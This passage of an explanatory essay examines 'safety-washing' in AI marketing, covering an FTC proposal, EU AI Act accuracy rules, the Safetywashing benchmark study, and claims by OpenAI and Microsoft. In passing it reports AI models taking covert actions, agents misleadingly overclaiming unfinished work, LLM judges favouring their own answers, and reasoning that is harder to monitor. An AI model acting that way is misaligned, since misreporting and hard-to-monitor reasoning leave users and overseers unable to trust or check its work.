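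Under the proposal, a company doesn't break the law just because technical limits cause its model to make mistakes such as hallucinations, even if the model is supposed to check itself. The company still can't invent a figure for how often those mistakes happen. The proposal could matter more for constitutional training. If a principle led the model to replace a correct answer with a more agreeable one, the FTC might be able to act against the developer, unless the developer had disclosed this more prominently than in a line in the terms of service.

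Two Republican commissioners approved the proposal on the instructions of a presidential executive order, and much of it is an attack on state AI laws, especially Colorado's. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to withdraw the statement and concentrate on protecting consumers. Even if the FTC adopts it, the statement will not create new legal duties, because it only describes how the agency intends to apply the existing test.

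### Industry reviews and European law

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the American advertising industry, also reviews AI claims. In 2025 it examined Microsoft's claim that 67 to 75 percent of users said Copilot made them more productive. It concluded that Microsoft's study showed what users believed about their productivity, which wasn't enough to support a claim about productivity itself, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. Testimonials about self-checking have the same weakness, because a customer who has watched a model correct itself may sincerely believe that it makes fewer mistakes. The FTC considers the division's decisions but doesn't have to follow them.

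The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their use. The provider's instructions for use must include the level of accuracy, how it was measured, the system's limitations, and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. People must be able to oversee the system, and the provider must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

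Buyers would get answers to many of their questions under these rules, but the rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, since an appropriate level depends on the use. A tool that summarises supply contracts would usually not count as high-risk, so its buyer would have to rely on the EU's general rules against misleading advertising.

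### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which most accounts trace to the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld. In 1986 he criticised hotels that saved on laundry by asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, but did little else to protect it. "Ethics-washing" spread in the late 2010s, when technology companies were publishing ethical principles and setting up advisory boards. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the term to attack the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped to write. He complained that the drafting group had given up its "red lines", the uses of AI that it would have ruled out entirely.

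Adam Scholl brought the idea to AI safety in a 2022 post called "Safetywashing" on the forum LessWrong. He compared some of the safety work at AI companies to a small butterfly reserve that an oil company owned and featured in expensive advertisements.

The comparison with greenwashing and ethics-washing is helpful up to a point. Environmental claims often concern something outsiders can measure, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and charges of ethics-washing usually concern promises and committees that change nothing. With self-checking, the technical work is often real and often improves the product, so the dispute is about whether to call that improvement "safety". The FTC has long published guidance on environmental marketing that advises companies against broad claims such as "eco-friendly" because they are so hard to support. No such guidance exists for "safe" or "aligned".

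### Do safety tests measure safety?

Ren and colleagues made the criticism testable in *Safetywashing* (2024), where they use the term for presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety. If a safety benchmark score depends mainly on how capable a model is, a developer can raise the score by building a bigger model and then announce progress on safety.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" combined each of dozens of models' results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using a standard statistical method that finds the weighting along which the models differ most. It then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark ranks the models in almost the same order as the capability score does.

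Many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. Others, including tests of social bias, correlated much less with capability. On questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, more capable models scored worse on safety because they knew more. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research focus on goals that are "empirically separable" from general progress in capability.

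A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general ability. Better eyesight may reduce accidents, and that would make roads safer even if glasses were invented for reading. The correlation is better evidence about where researchers should spend their effort, since improvements that come with every larger model will probably arrive anyway. It also describes only models available in 2024, and developers may since have found ways to improve a safety score without improving ability.

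Later experiments are good evidence against the claim that all measured progress on safety is progress in capability. Training against covert actions made them much rarer in o3, and training on ethical advice made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave much less often in fictional dilemmas. Both experiments compared versions of the same model, so the gains can't have come from using a larger or generally more capable one.

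### Is self-checking a capability or a safety feature?

An agent's ability to find and repair its own mistakes looks mostly like a capability by the standard that Ren and colleagues propose. Among the ten agents tested on command-line tasks, repair rates and final success rates were closely correlated, so a company that marketed the repair rate as a safety feature would largely be marketing the success rate. The ability also helps with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. An agent that tests its code thoroughly will write better accounting software, and it will also write better malware if it agrees to write malware.

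Honest reporting doesn't necessarily improve with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol is a very capable model, yet nearly all of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Yang and colleagues also found that greater ability didn't reduce the tendency of LLM judges to favour their own answers. A vendor could fairly claim a safety improvement if it showed that its agent admitted unfinished work more often at the same level of skill.

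Developers can reply, with some justification, that customers don't care about this distinction. If a check halves the share of contract summaries with a wrong notice date, a company will miss fewer deadlines. In a hospital, a similar reduction in errors could prevent injuries. Such an improvement is relevant to safety even if it comes from a more capable model.

But the benefit depends on how customers respond. If the company is so pleased that it gives the product twice as many contracts, it will get as many wrong dates as before. If it also stops reading the summaries because the product checks itself, more of those dates will go unnoticed. Calling the product "safer" is then accurate for each summary but not for the company's contracts as a whole. A vendor can't control all of this, but its advertising influences how much customers check.

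Developers also point out that they publish unflattering results, which a company intent on safety-washing would be unlikely to do. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reported failures of judgment in its own model. These disclosures are strong evidence that the companies don't conceal everything inconvenient, but weaker evidence that their advertising is fair, because the disclosures appear in long technical documents while the praise appears on product pages. By the FTC's reasoning about headlines, a company can mislead on its website even if its system card is candid.

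### Two claims compared

The Astra system card reports a real safety improvement, in resistance to attacks, but words it loosely. It mentions recognised mistakes and resistance to attacks close together, which could be read as presenting a general ability to reason as a protection, and no result in the card isolates self-correction. The passage would be safety-washing if OpenAI offered the model's ability to notice mistakes as a substitute for testing its resistance to attacks.

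Microsoft's groundedness detection is a separate check that leaves the original model unchanged, so it would be unfair to call it a capability relabelled as safety. It can also prevent harm. But Microsoft writes of "guaranteeing" accurate medical information, and a comparison with sources can't guarantee that.

The word "guaranteeing" could mislead a developer even if the writer was only careless. The FTC's test is based on that effect, so the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Microsoft could reasonably argue that developers are experts who would understand the limits, but a developer might repeat the promise to patients who wouldn't.

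People who accuse a company of safety-washing often mean that it misleads on purpose, and a badly chosen word is poor evidence of that. Better evidence would be that the company kept using a claim after its own tests contradicted it, or removed a limitation its researchers had asked for. OpenAI's record with Astra is mixed by this standard. It soon expanded its caveats about clean test results, which suggests it wanted readers to understand them. But it repeated the "most aligned" slogan to business customers without mentioning the loss of monitorability it already knew about.
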